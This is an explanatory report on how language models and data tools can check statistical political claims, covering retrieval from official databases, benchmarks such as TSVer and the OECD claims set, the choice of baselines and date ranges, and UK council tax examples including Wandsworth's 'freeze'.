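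A model that works from memory has trouble keeping the versions apart. Crane and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures for US GDP growth from 1980 to 2019 with both the first release and the fully revised figure. They looked for the weight w that gave the best fit to this formula:

model's figure = w × first release + (1 − w) × revised figure

A model with a perfect memory would give the first release a weight (w) of 0 when asked for revised figures and 1 when asked for first releases. The actual weights were 0.41 and 0.66. Suppose an office first published growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. The formula gives about 2.6% for the revised figure and 2.3% for the first release, neither of which the office published. This is only a tendency, because the model's answers typically fell about 1.4 percentage points away from the formula. But a more precise prompt won't fix the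 problem, since Crane and colleagues specified which version they wanted and still got a mixture.

### Searching the web

Web search works well for figures that many pages repeat. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen major US indicators every hour before each official release. They continued for five days after the release as a check, and the estimates quickly settled on the official value. The UK's GDP in 1973 is harder to find. MRS chose it for the small trial described earlier because the figure predates the web, and the testers assumed that only a few specialised sites would have it. Research Live reported that only one of the chatbots was right the first time.

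In the fullest comparison of models on political claims, from November 2025, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". From memory, the standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning at length can't supply a figure that a model doesn't have, and models trained to reason this way before answering did little better. Their gains were about 0.06 where there were any, and one Gemini model did slightly worse than its standard version.

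Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35 but lowered the Gemini models' scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of about 6,100 answers, and its reasoning version never did, so these two models may have made little use of the search results. GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret because many of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

GPT-4o achieved the highest macro-F1, 0.90, when given nine summaries with each claim from a database of 24,451 summarised PolitiFact articles. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the summary for the exact claim was among the top three search results 96% of the time, so the model mostly had to match the claim to its summary and repeat the label. Finding earlier verdicts is useful because politicians often repeat claims that somebody has already checked, but the result doesn't show that models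 can derive an answer from data.

### Querying the statistics directly

Searching for PolitiFact summaries worked so well partly because a fact-check restates the claim in ordinary prose. A statistical table's description has much less in common with a politician's sentence. A system that queries a statistical database usually ranks the tables by how well their descriptions match the claim, then queries the best match or the best few.

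Keyword search ranks tables by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so it can connect "jobless" with "unemployment". In Lageweg and colleagues' test, keyword search placed 36% of the necessary tables among its first five results for English questions and 14% for Dutch ones. An embedding model trained on similar questions placed 71% there for English and 61% for Dutch.

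The OECD claims dataset, published in May 2026, tests the whole process. It contains 78,503 synthetic claims in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi, based on the 434 very large tables mentioned earlier. Software picked out notable data points, and a model turned them into sentences. The claims follow six patterns based on semantic frames that are common in fact-checked statements:

| Type of claim | Pattern | Data needed to check it |
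|---|---|---|
| Have-Trait | A country has a given value in a given year | One figure |
| Change-Over-Time | It went from one value to another | Two figures |
| Change-in-Rank | It moved from one rank to another | All countries in two years |
| Top-K | It is among the top or bottom three or five | All countries in one year |
| Constant-Change | It has risen or fallen for at least eight years running | One country in every year of the run |
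| Historical-Extreme | It has its highest or lowest value in at least ten years | One country in every year of the period |

The researchers produced false claims by altering a number, rank, period or direction, for example by doubling a value. This makes the test easier in one respect than real political fact-checking, where a misleading claim often uses a genuine number from an unsuitable series. The test claims also follow patterns that name the country, the measure and the dates, which politicians often leave out.

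Even so, the researchers' own checker was right on only 9.3% of the full test set. It used Qwen3-30B to split each claim into parts, chose the table with the closest description for each part, wrote a SQL query and judged the result. Guessing "true" or "false" at random would have scored about 50%, but the checker could also answer "not enough information". It did so in 53% of its verdicts, although the tables contained the data for every claim.

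Retrieval was the main bottleneck. The checker found the right table 32% of the time and the right data within it 18% of the time. On 317 human-reviewed claims, its accuracy was 15.5% with the tables it found and 36.0% when the researchers supplied the right one. Finding the right rows and columns was also a serious problem, since the checker still failed on most claims when given the right table.

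The checker had used the right table for 75% of its "true" verdicts but only 37% of its "false" ones. If a system like this checked politicians' claims, its "false" verdicts would be much less trustworthy than its "true" ones.

Newer models are much better at writing the query, but they still depend on the search to find the right tables. In a November 2026 test by Lageweg and colleagues, when GPT 6 had the right tables, it scored 0.74 on a measure of how well the numbers it returned matched the correct ones. Its score fell to 0.52 when it had to use the five tables that the embedding search ranked highest. For 35% of the questions, those five tables did not include everything it needed. GPT 6 couldn't search again, so an agent that could inspect the tables and try another search might recover some of this loss.

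The strict score of 0.10 mentioned earlier understates GPT 6's performance. Asked how much electricity suppliers delivered to the culture, sports and recreation sector in the town of Amstelveen in 2010, GPT 6 returned the right value but left out the columns for the place, year and sector, so the strict score counted the answer as wrong. When the models had the right tables, 17% to 53% of the answers in each run contained exactly the right values from the right data but scored zero, even under a more lenient version of the rule. A person checking a political claim would accept most of these answers.

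More worryingly, the models tended to make the same mistakes. On 45 of 307 English questions, all four tested models chose wrong codes even though they had the right tables. Taking a vote among several models wouldn't catch these errors. It would be better to show the label and definition of every code next to the answer, so that a reader could notice that "small" had become "101 to 201 pupils". A model that finds the right cells can still reach the wrong verdict if it makes an arithmetic mistake.

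### Connections offered by statistical offices

Statistical offices have begun giving models direct access to their data. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and software. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT query more than 1,000 tables for free, with data going back to 1920 (*MCP Servers*). India's statistics ministry, Mexico's statistical institute and the OECD presented their work on such servers at a webinar in April 2026, according to *MCP Servers for Statistics, Poverty Prediction and Data Quality* (2026). The IMF's StatGPT, described earlier, works similarly.

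The World Bank's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination* explains the process with a question about Nigeria's GDP growth in 2020. The assistant sends a request with the indicator code NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG, the country code NGA and the year. The World Bank's database returns the value with details of its source, and the assistant puts the value in its answer. Such lookups could make a large difference for countries whose figures models can't reproduce from memory. Many of the African statistics that Claude Opus 5 got wrong came from this database, so one correct request would have been enough to find each one.

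The assistant still has to choose the right code. The World Bank's code for growth in GDP per person is NY.GDP.PCAP.KD.ZG, which differs from the one above by only three letters. In a country with a fast-growing population, GDP can rise while GDP per person falls, so the wrong code could reverse the verdict. Both figures come from the World Bank, so a reader who saw only the source would have no reason to doubt either.

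There is little evidence on how accurately assistants use these connections. Lageweg and colleagues' test is probably the best guide, because it measures how well a model chooses the table and the codes, which are the steps a connection leaves to the model. A model can also ignore the data it receives or fill a gap from memory. The *MCP Server for interacting with Statistics Canada Web Data Services API* comes with a warning that models "may fabricate data" and advice to verify important figures against the official source. A checker can reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy the figure from the database into the answer, instead of having the model retype it.

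### When a figure is missing, late or disputed

If a checker finds no suitable series, either none exists or the search failed. The OECD results suggest that the search is often at fault, since that checker so often answered "not enough information" about claims that the tables could settle. A checker that gives this answer should list the tables and codes it tried, so that a person can look further. Lageweg and colleagues included no unanswerable questions, so their scores don't show whether models notice when an office has withdrawn a figure or keeps it confidential.

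A related series is sometimes enough to check a claim. The payroll count from the Boris Johnson example doesn't give the total number of people in work, but at 29.3 million it is high enough to refute a claim that the total was below 29 million. In other cases the checker can only report the closest series and explain how it differs from the one in the claim.

Official figures are published with a delay, and models readily supply numbers that don't exist yet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Crane and colleagues quarterly figures up to 2027, although its training data ended in April 2024. Their instructions required an answer every time, so this doesn't show whether the model would decline if allowed to. The model also got past release dates wrong, and on a typical day in the past there was a good chance that it would treat at least one major US figure as published before its release. A checker should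 take release dates from the statistical office's calendar and use the latest figures that were available to the speaker.

In the meantime, a clearly labeled estimate can help readers. Over six months, GPT-5 tied with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists on Zhao and colleagues' combined score for the sixteen US indicators. But even a good estimate can't show that a politician misquoted an official figure that hasn't been published yet.

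Credible sources sometimes disagree. Afolabi and colleagues handled this in their 54-country test by choosing one source for each indicator. That keeps a test consistent, but a checker that did the same would hide the disagreement from its readers. It should instead compare the claim with each credible source. If every source leads to the same verdict, the disagreement doesn't matter for this claim. Otherwise, the checker should report which sources support the claim and whether any source has lost its official accreditation. It should leave the verdict open unless there is a good reason to prefer one source.

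## Choosing the baseline and the date range

A speaker can choose the years that suit the argument, even when every source agrees on the figures. The baseline is the year, place or group that the speaker compares a figure with, and the date range is the period over which the speaker measures a change. Politicians often state neither, so the checker has to choose them, and that choice can reverse the verdict.

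### One series, opposite claims

MHCLG puts the average Band D bill in England, including parish and adult social care precepts, at £1,444 in 2012-13, £1,966 in 2022-23, £2,171 in 2024-25 and £2,392 in 2026-27. Those four figures can support all of these claims about the two years since 2024-25:

| Claim | Earlier period | Earlier rise | Rise from 2024-25 to 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council tax is rising faster than it used to | 2012-13 to 2024-25 | 3.5% a year | 5.0% a year |
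| Council tax is rising more slowly than it used to | 2022-23 to 2024-25 | 5.1% a year | 5.0% a year |
| Bills are going up by more pounds than before | 2022-23 to 2024-25 | £205 | £221 |

The yearly rates are compound averages, which make periods of different lengths comparable:

average yearly growth = (end value / start value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

For the two latest years, the compound annual growth rate is (2,392 / 2,171)^(1/2) − 1, or 5.0%. Dividing the total percentage rise by the number of years ignores compounding, and would give 4.2% instead of 3.5% for 2012-13 to 2024-25.

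The long-run average of 3.5% is low mainly because of its first few years. Until 2015-16, the government paid a grant to councils that froze or cut their council tax, and the average bill rose by only 0.9% a year from 2012-13 to 2015-16. It then rose by 4.3% a year up to 2024-25, while councils could also use the adult social care precept. Starting the comparison in the freeze years therefore makes recent rises look steeper.

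An unusual year can also distort a baseline. In 2022-23, most households in bands A to D received a one-off energy rebate of £150, which the series leaves out. A speaker who subtracted it from that year's average Band D bill could describe the next year's rise as 13.7% instead of 5.1%.

### Who held office, and what happened to prices

Checking a claim about a party's record requires a date when responsibility passed from one government to the next. Councils set their rates in February and March for the year that starts in April. Labour replaced the Conservatives in national government in July 2024, when the 2024-25 rates were already in force, so 2024-25 is the right baseline for a claim about bills under Labour. The average bill has risen by £221, or 10.2%, from that baseline. A model that treated 2024-25 as Labour's first year because Labour took office in 2024 would use 2023-24 as the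 baseline and report a rise of £327, or 15.8%.

The Conservatives' record is harder to date. They entered government in 2010, in coalition with the Liberal Democrats until 2015, so the natural baseline is 2010-11, the last year for which councils set rates under Labour. MHCLG's table starts two years later, so the 3.5% average covers most but not all of the Conservatives' time in office, and a checker should say so.

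Councils of all parties set these rates, which weakens any claim that credits or blames ministers. But ministers decide how far a council can raise its charge without holding a referendum, and 274 of the 384 authorities with such a limit raised their charge to that limit in 2026-27. So national policy strongly influences the average, though choosing the right dates can't establish how much of a rise it caused.

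Inflation can turn two nearly identical rises into opposite results. The formula for a change in real terms is:

real change = (1 + cash rise) / (1 + inflation) − 1

The average council tax bill rose by 5.1% in 2023-24 and 5.0% in 2025-26. According to the Office for National Statistics, consumer prices rose by 8.7% in the year to April 2023 and by 3.5% in the year to April 2025. In real terms, the average bill therefore fell by 3.3% in 2023-24 and rose by 1.4% in 2025-26. A Conservative could truthfully say that council tax fell in real terms in 2023-24, and a Labour politician could reply, also truthfully, that bills rose by slightly less in cash terms in 2025-26.

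The checker also has to choose which period's inflation figure to use. Inflation fell quickly during 2023-24, so the average for the whole financial year would show a much smaller real cut than the April figure. Either method is defensible if the checker states it and uses it for both governments.

### Treating a claim as a query with adjustable dates

Database researchers worked on this problem before language models were widely used. *Computational Fact Checking through Query Perturbations* (Wu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) proposes writing the claim as a database query whose dates a program can change. The program runs the query with many other dates and compares the results with the original result.

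The paper's main example comes from a 2007 debate between Republican presidential candidates. Rudy Giuliani, mayor of New York City from 1994 to 2001, said that adoptions "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. The query for such a claim has three settings: the length of each period in years (w), the final year of the later period (t), and the number of years between the two periods' end dates (d).

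result = total for the w years ending in t / total for the w years ending in t − d

Giuliani's figure came from w = 6, t = 2001 and d = 6, which compares 1996–2001 with 1990–1995. Other dates give very different results:

| Comparison | Change in adoptions |
|---|---|
| 1990–1995 with 1996–2001 (Giuliani's figure) | +66.5% |
| Start of his time in office with the end (used by FactCheck.org) | +17% |
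| His first term, 1994–1997, with his second, 1998–2001 | −1% |

The earlier period in Giuliani's comparison includes two years when he was already mayor, so it doesn't cleanly separate the years before and after he took office. The six-year totals also hide a decline in adoptions from a peak of about 4,000 in 1997 to about 2,700 in 2001, according to approximate yearly figures in *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020).

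The 1% fall is selective too, because it leaves out the years before Giuliani took office. Comparing 1991–1994, mostly before he was mayor, with 1998–2001 again gives a rise of 65% to 70%. A fair summary would need more than one comparison to show that adoptions were much higher under Giuliani than in the early 1990s but fell during his second term.

Wu and colleagues found the 1991–1994 comparison while testing whether a program could work out which dates a vague claim was based on. They gave it Giuliani's percentage and his years in office, and it searched for sensible periods that gave a similar figure. The comparison he had used came second on its list. A checker can use this method when a politician gives a number without dates, but a match doesn't prove that the speaker used those dates.

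Some alternative dates make more sense than others, so the program weights them. For Giuliani's adoption claim, it gives extra weight to periods and gaps that are multiples of four years, because the city's mayors serve four-year terms. It gives less weight to dates further from the original ones, and the weight falls fastest for changes to the final year, since 2001 was Giuliani's last in office. These rules can't be derived from the adoption figures alone, because they depend on knowing how long a mayor's term is.

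Wu and colleagues then score the claim. For each alternative, they first measure how much stronger or weaker the result is than the original:

strength = alternative result / original result − 1

With weights that add up to 1, three scores follow:

- Fairness is the weighted average of the strengths. A negative score means that the claim overstates the change.
- Robustness is exp(−S), where S is the weighted average of the squared strengths, with any alternative stronger than the original counted as zero. A score of 1 means that no alternative weakens the claim.
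- Uniqueness is the share of all the settings that give a weaker result than the original.

The council tax series can serve as a small test. Suppose a speaker says that the yearly growth rate since 2024-25 is 1.44 times the rate from 2012-13 to 2024-25. A checker tries two other starting years for the earlier period and gives all three the same weight:

| Start of earlier period | Later rate / earlier rate | Strength |
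|---|---|---|
| 2012-13 (the claim) | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2015-16 | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| 2022-23 | 0.98 | −0.32 |

Fairness is −0.17, so the claim overstates the acceleration. Uniqueness is 0.67, because two of the three settings give a weaker result. Robustness is 0.95, which looks reassuring even though one alternative reverses the conclusion. This happens because squaring shrinks moderate differences, and the formula gives no extra weight to a change from "faster" to "slower". Such reversals usually matter most for a political claim, so a checker should count them separately.

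The method can also measure how far the dates must move before a claim reverses. Wu and colleagues compared two claims about US unemployment, each based on six-month averages 30 months apart. One, dated October 2009, showed a rise of 115%, and the other, dated November 2010, showed a rise of 88%. To turn the first rise into a fall, the program had to move the date forward by a year and cut the gap to 12 months. For the second, it only had to move the date by eight months and cut the gap to 24 months. The later claim was easier to overturn because unemployment had begun to fall.

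A baseline can also be a person or group. A television advert in 2010 claimed that Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman, had voted the same way as Republican leaders 65% of the time. The figure came from comparing his votes in 2010 with those of John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives. Starting the count in 2009 lowered it to about 60%, and starting in 2007 lowered it to about 54%. But comparing Marshall with another Democrat was more useful. Many votes in Congress are uncontroversial, so even Jim Clyburn, one of the Democratic leaders in the House, had voted the same way as Boehner 44% of the time since 2007.

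### Counting how often the conclusion survives

Asudeh and colleagues offer a simpler score that counts reversals directly. They call it support:

support = valid pairs of dates that back the statement / all valid pairs of dates

Their example is the absurd claim that summers in the northern hemisphere are colder than winters. Someone could defend it with real data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where the average temperature was 58°F on 18 August 2012 and 66°F on 15 March. For each city in a set, the researchers compared every winter day with every summer day. Fewer than 1.8% of these pairs supported the claim. The highest share in any city was 10%, in Beersheba, Israel.

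The result depends heavily on which pairs count as valid. Comparing a summer day in Vancouver with a winter day in Beersheba would have produced more support for the claim, so the researchers compared each city only with itself. They also defined winter as 1 December to 1 March, which would have excluded the March day in their own opening example.

The same count works for the claim that council tax bills have risen faster since 2024-25 than they did before. The earlier period can start in any of the 12 years from 2012-13 to 2023-24. The first ten starting years give average rises of between 3.5% and 4.6% a year, all below the recent 5.0%, and the last two give 5.1%. Support for "faster" is therefore 10 out of 12, or 0.83, and support for "slower" is 0.17. The claim that council tax has gone up has a support of 1, because the later bill is higher in all 105 pairs of years in the table.

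A support of 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the twelve periods are far from independent tests. They overlap, and all of them include the rise in 2024-25. The score also depends on how far back the checker goes. With only the five latest starting years, support for "faster" falls to 3 out of 5. There is no obvious score below which a claim counts as cherry-picked, and Asudeh and colleagues leave the choice of valid dates to someone who knows the subject.

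Other tools build on this work. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive system that calculates support and suggests statements that the data support better. These suggestions could be more useful to a reader than a low score, because they show what the speaker could fairly have claimed. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* (Lin, Youngmann and colleagues) applies a similar idea to groups, to catch broad statements that hide large subgroups in which the opposite is true. For example, the national average for council tax could rise while bills in some areas fell.

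The computation is fast. Asudeh and colleagues' exact method took 46 seconds on 10 million share prices, and a table of yearly council tax bills has 15 rows. The hard part is turning a politician's sentence into a query and deciding which other dates are reasonable. None of these systems used a language model for that, but a language model seems best suited to this part of the job. It can probably supply the date a government took office, the length of a mayor's term, and the fact that 2020 was an unusual year for almost every economic series.

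### TSVer, a test of whether models choose the right dates

The most direct evidence on how well language models do this comes from *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025), a test that requires a model to choose both the data and the dates. It contains 304 real claims checked by 41 fact-checking organisations, with Africa Check, Full Fact and PolitiFact contributing the most. Models check the claims against 400 yearly series from Our World in Data, a non-profit site that republishes figures from official bodies and other sources. *TSVer* leaves out claims that a simple lookup could settle and favours those that involve several countries or series, or that are vague about dates.

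People recruited online annotated the claims in two rounds. In the first, they read the claim and the published fact-check, selected the relevant series, marked every range of years useful for checking the claim, and explained each choice. The fact-checks gave them context that the data lacked. For example, fact-checkers often refer to 2005 and 2016 for climate claims because of the Kyoto and Paris agreements.

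In the second round, different people saw the claim and the selected data but not the fact-check. They chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The researchers gave them calculations for each range, such as the percentage change and the largest fall in a single year. The researchers also gave them statements written by GPT-4o, which the participants had to check before using.

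Agreement on the verdicts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is what random choices would produce and 1 is perfect:

agreement score = (observed agreement − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

The 0.25 is the chance that two people choosing at random among four verdicts would pick the same one. A score of 0.77 therefore means pairs of people agreed about 83% of the time. But they all saw date ranges that others had already selected, so the score doesn't show whether people would independently choose the same dates. Strong and Vlachos give no agreement score for the ranges, which makes it hard to know how well even a careful person would do on that part of the test.

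To measure a model's choice of evidence, the researchers devised the Time Series Coverage Score. For each claim, it multiplies two numbers, and the final score is the average over all the claims:

coverage = F1 for the choice of series × average overlap of the dates

overlap = years in both ranges / years in either range

F1 combines precision and recall. The model gets no credit for dates in a series that the annotators didn't select. Suppose the annotators chose emissions and GDP, both for 1990–2020, and a model chooses emissions for 1990–2019 and population for 1990–2020. One of the model's two series is correct, and it found one of the annotators' two, so precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is F1. The emissions dates overlap for 30 of the 31 years, or 0.97. The coverage score for this claim is 0.5 × 0.97, or 0.48.

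The models worked in stages. They first read the titles of the 400 series and listed the relevant ones, then chose countries and date ranges, and finally received the selected data as text and gave a verdict. They knew the date of the claim but couldn't see the fact-check. The researchers set aside 24 claims as examples and tested the models on the other 280. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100:

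| Model | Verdict accuracy | Macro-F1 | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 63.57 | 54.10 | 27.87 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 62.86 | 52.63 | 25.83 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 62.14 | 48.06 | 20.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.36 | 39.61 | 15.41 |
| Ministral 8B (December 2025) | 54.29 | 42.31 | 11.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.21 | 24.46 | 3.19 |

The top three models are practically tied on accuracy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got only four more claims right than Mistral Large. Their scores are also less impressive than they seem, because about 54% of the claims in the full collection are refuted. A checker that always answered "refuted" would come within about ten points of the best model.

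Mistral Large almost matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on verdicts despite a much lower coverage score. A model can evidently reach many of the right verdicts without choosing the same evidence as the annotators. It may still have enough of the data, it may recognise the sort of claim that fact-checkers tend to reject, or the published fact-check may have been in its training set. When Strong and Vlachos compared the facts in the models' explanations with those in the human explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.36 and GPT-5.2 scored 46.51, so a correct verdict often came with a rather different justification.

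The smaller models failed mostly because they retrieved too much data. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved about 10 series per claim and GPT-5.2 about 8, compared with 61 for Ministral 8B and 112 for Llama 3.1 8B. For 42.5% of the claims, Llama 3.1 8B received more data than it could read and produced no verdict. This failure provides little evidence about how well the model judges dates, and a system that queried the data instead of reading them as text could avoid it.

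No TSVer scores appear to have been published for models newer than GPT-5.2, so the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The low coverage scores are also hard to interpret because each is the product of two numbers, one for the choice of series and one for the dates. A model that got 0.53 on both would score only 28 out of 100. The researchers don't report the two parts separately, so readers can't tell how much each model lost by choosing the wrong years.

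### The year that changed Boris Johnson's claim

A small error in the dates can matter more than the coverage score suggests. One TSVer claim, made by Boris Johnson in 2021, concerned the UK's greenhouse gas emissions and economic growth. The annotators checked it against data for 1990 to 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose 1990, the usual baseline for climate claims, but stopped at 2019 and used that period as evidence in Johnson's favour. The original fact-check had noted that his figures were out of date and that they left out the extraordinary effect of the pandemic.

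The two ranges share 30 of 31 years, so the overlap score is 0.97, even though the missing year was the one the fact-checkers considered important. A model that had chosen 1970 to 2020 would have had every figure it needed but scored only 0.61. The score measures how closely a model reproduces the annotators' choice, but a checker also needs to know whether the years the model left out would change the answer.

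Either end date is defensible. Ending in 2019 gives a better picture of the long-term relationship between growth and emissions, because the fall in GDP in 2020 came from a public health emergency. Ending in 2020 describes the country's position when Johnson spoke. A checker could accept 2019 if he was describing a long-term trend, as long as it mentioned the later figures, but a claim about the present needed the latest data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistake was to use one range without testing the other.

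### A procedure for checking the dates

A checker, whether a person or a model, can handle most of these problems in five steps:

1. State the claim's own dates, and say which ones the speaker gave and which ones the checker inferred. If there is a figure but no dates, look for ranges that would produce it, and list all the plausible ones.
2. Test the claim on those dates, using the figures available when the speaker made it.
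3. List conventional alternatives before calculating any of them. Good candidates are the last figure set before a change of government, an earlier period of the same length, the longest run with consistent definitions, and any baseline fixed by law or treaty. If the range starts or ends in an exceptional year, test it with and without that year.
4. Run the same query for each alternative, changing only the dates.
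5. Report whether the verdict changes, which dates change it, and by how much.

Doing step 3 before step 4 guards against cherry-picking by the checker. A model asked to find a problem with a claim can try dozens of date ranges and report only the one that contradicts the speaker. Using a fixed list of date ranges for politicians of every party makes this harder. It also lets others repeat the check by running the same queries.

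Here is the result for the claim that council tax has risen faster under Labour than it did under the Conservatives. The last column compares the actual average bill in 2026-27 with what it would have been if bills had kept rising at the earlier rate:

| Start of the earlier period | Yearly rise to 2024-25 | Claim holds? | Actual bill in 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012-13, the first year in the table | 3.5% | Yes | £68 higher |
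| 2015-16, the last year of the freeze grants | 4.3% | Yes | £29 higher |
| 2022-23, for two periods of equal length | 5.1% | No | £5 lower |

The direction of the comparison changes with the baseline, but the gap is only about £5 a year when the answer is "slower", compared with £29 or £68 when it is "faster". A useful answer would be that bills have risen faster since 2024-25 than the average since 2012-13, but at almost the same rate as in the two years before. If the speaker had named 2012-13 as the starting point, the claim would be correct, and the comparison with the most recent years would belong in a note about context.

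## Accounting for what the claim leaves out, such as local levies

A claim can use the right series and fair dates but still mislead because it covers only part of what people pay. On 10 February 2026, the London borough of Wandsworth told residents in *Council Tax freeze for the fourth year in a row* (2026) that it was "freezing your Council Tax for the fourth consecutive year". In April, every full Band D bill in the borough went up by at least £30, because the council had frozen one element of the tax and the other elements rose.

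### What Wandsworth froze

A Wandsworth council tax bill combines the borough's own charge, which includes the adult social care precept, with a charge from the Greater London Authority, mainly for police, fire and transport. Some households also pay a levy towards the upkeep of Wimbledon and Putney Commons.

For 2026-27, Wandsworth Council's *Council Tax bands and charges* gives a Band D charge of £509.84 for the borough and £510.51 for the GLA, which makes £1,020.35. Where the £41.38 levy applies, the total is £1,061.73. The figures for the year before come from the booklet Wandsworth Council's *Information on your Council Tax 2025/26*, and comparing the two years gives a different answer for each meaning of "council tax":

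| What "council tax" could mean (Band D) | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borough's charge for general services | £409.80 | £409.80 | None |
| The borough's whole charge, without the levy | £499.69 | £509.84 | +2.0% |
| The full bill in most of the borough | £990.07 | £1,020.35 | +3.1% |
| The full bill in the levy area | £1,030.17 | £1,061.73 | +3.1% |

The first row has to be calculated. In the 2025-26 booklet, £89.89 of the borough's charge is for adult social care, which leaves £409.80 for everything else. The same subtraction for 2024-25 also gives £409.80. In 2026-27 the borough's charge rose by £10.15, exactly 2% of the £507.37 it charged on average the year before, so the care precept accounts for the whole rise. The council therefore froze the general element to the penny. But the care precept is also the council's own charge, so it would be wrong to say that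 the council froze its share and only the GLA raised bills. The GLA added £20.13, about two thirds of the increase, and the borough added the other £10.15.

The council's stated overall rise of 3.1% looks slightly wrong at first. It gives the two parts as 2% and 4.1%, and each part makes up about half of the bill:

0.505 × 2.0% + 0.495 × 4.1% = 3.04%

That rounds to 3.0%. In pounds, the rise is £30.28 on £990.07, or 3.06%, which rounds to 3.1%. The council was right, and the discrepancy comes from combining percentages that it had already rounded. A model should therefore work from the amounts in pounds whenever they are available.

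The news report *Council confirms plans to only hike council tax by 2 per cent* gave a third total, saying average Band D households would pay £1,028.21. No full Band D bill in the borough is for that amount, because it is an average that spreads the levy across the whole borough. In 2025-26 the levy area contained the equivalent of 28,070 Band D homes, 19% of the borough's 146,613. Dividing the levy's £1,125,557 by all 146,613 gives £7.68, which is the difference between the £990.07 that most Band D households paid and the borough average of £997.75. For 2026-27 the difference is £7.86.

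Mixing these totals produces a false rise. *Labour council warned of ‘potential to mislead’ taxpayers over frozen tax claim*, Bennett's article for the radio station LBC, gives £990.07 as the "average" rate, although it is the charge in most of the borough. A model that took this as last year's average and £1,028.21 as this year's would report a rise of 3.9%.

The single-year figures also don't show how the care precept accumulates. MHCLG explains in a footnote that each year's increase becomes part of the next year's starting point. Its figure of £35 for the precept in the average English bill therefore covers only the latest increase. In Wandsworth the latest increase is £10.15, but the accumulated precept is about £100, almost a fifth of the borough's charge. Over two of the four "frozen" years, from 2024-25 to 2026-27, the bill in most of the borough rose by £59.21, or 6.2%.

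### The ruling on "frozen"

Lord Udny-Lister and Sir Paul Beresford, two Conservatives who had each led the council, complained to the statistics regulator. Their complaint, published by the UK Statistics Authority, quoted the council's website as saying that bills had risen by 2.4% in 2025-26. That number is doubtful, because the booklet's figures give a rise of 3.0% for that year. The commons levy rose by 2.4%, so somebody may have copied the wrong percentage. The error made the omission look smaller than it was but didn't affect their argument.

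The authority's interim chair, Penny Young, replied to the council on 23 March. In *Letter from Penny Young to Cllr Simon Hogg Council Tax increases* (Young, 2026), she judged the claim by how "a reasonable person would interpret the statement" without additional information. She concluded that people would take "frozen" to refer to their total bill. Some of the council's material mentioned "the main element", and its website gave the details, but much of the promotional material lacked this context, and she found that it had "the potential to mislead" residents.

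That is weaker than a verdict of "false", and the ruling wasn't binding. Young told the complainants that councils' publicity is not official statistics and that she had considered it only on an advisory basis. The local government minister, McGovern, declined to comment on individual cases when asked in Parliament what the government was doing about such publicity (*Social Services*, 2026).

Replying to LBC, a spokesperson for the local Labour party, which runs the council, said the party was proud to have frozen council tax for four years and that its communications made clear this meant the main element. This defence is partly right. The February announcement refers to the main element in its second paragraph and to the 2% care precept further down, but it leaves out the GLA's increase and the total bill, and its headline has no qualification. A model that reads the whole announcement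 may therefore rate the claim more leniently than a resident who saw only a leaflet. It should check the wording the audience saw and report which version it checked.

### Two parties with the lowest average rise

Some claims omit which places the speaker counted. Before the local elections of May 2026, Reform UK and the Conservatives both claimed the lowest council tax rises in England. Full Fact's *Why do Reform and the Conservatives both claim they’ve delivered the lowest* (2026) broadly reproduced both sets of figures and traced the difference to the councils each party had included.

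Much of England has two tiers of local government, with a county council responsible for social care and several smaller district councils beneath it. Elsewhere a single council does everything. Reform counted county and single-tier councils, which Full Fact calls upper-tier councils. The Conservatives counted every council under a party's majority control, including districts. Districts don't charge the care precept, so they could raise their charges by up to about 3% (or £5, if that was more) without a referendum, compared with about 5% for most upper-tier councils. According to MHCLG, district charges rose by an average of 2.5% in 2026-27 and county charges by 4.6%. Counting districts therefore lowers the average for a party that runs many of them, but not for Reform, which ran none.

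An invented example shows how far this can distort a comparison:

| | Upper-tier councils | Districts | Average of all its councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10, up 4.9% on average | 30, up 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Party B | 10, up 4.5% on average | 2, up 2.3% | 4.1% |

Party B had lower rises in both kinds of council but a higher overall average, an example of Simpson's paradox. The average is also a poor guide to bills, because districts charge far less than counties. The average district charge went up by about £5 and the average county charge by about £79. A household in a two-tier area pays both, and together they rose by about 4.4%, compared with 3.55% for a simple average of the two percentages.

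The Institute for Fiscal Studies told Full Fact that the Conservatives' method compared "apples and pears" and that Reform's looked "more reasonable". It recommended separate averages for districts and for councils with social care duties. David Phillips, its head of local government finance, also cautioned against giving Reform too much credit, because Reform-led councils had generally gained from a change in how the government shares out funding, which may have made smaller rises easier.

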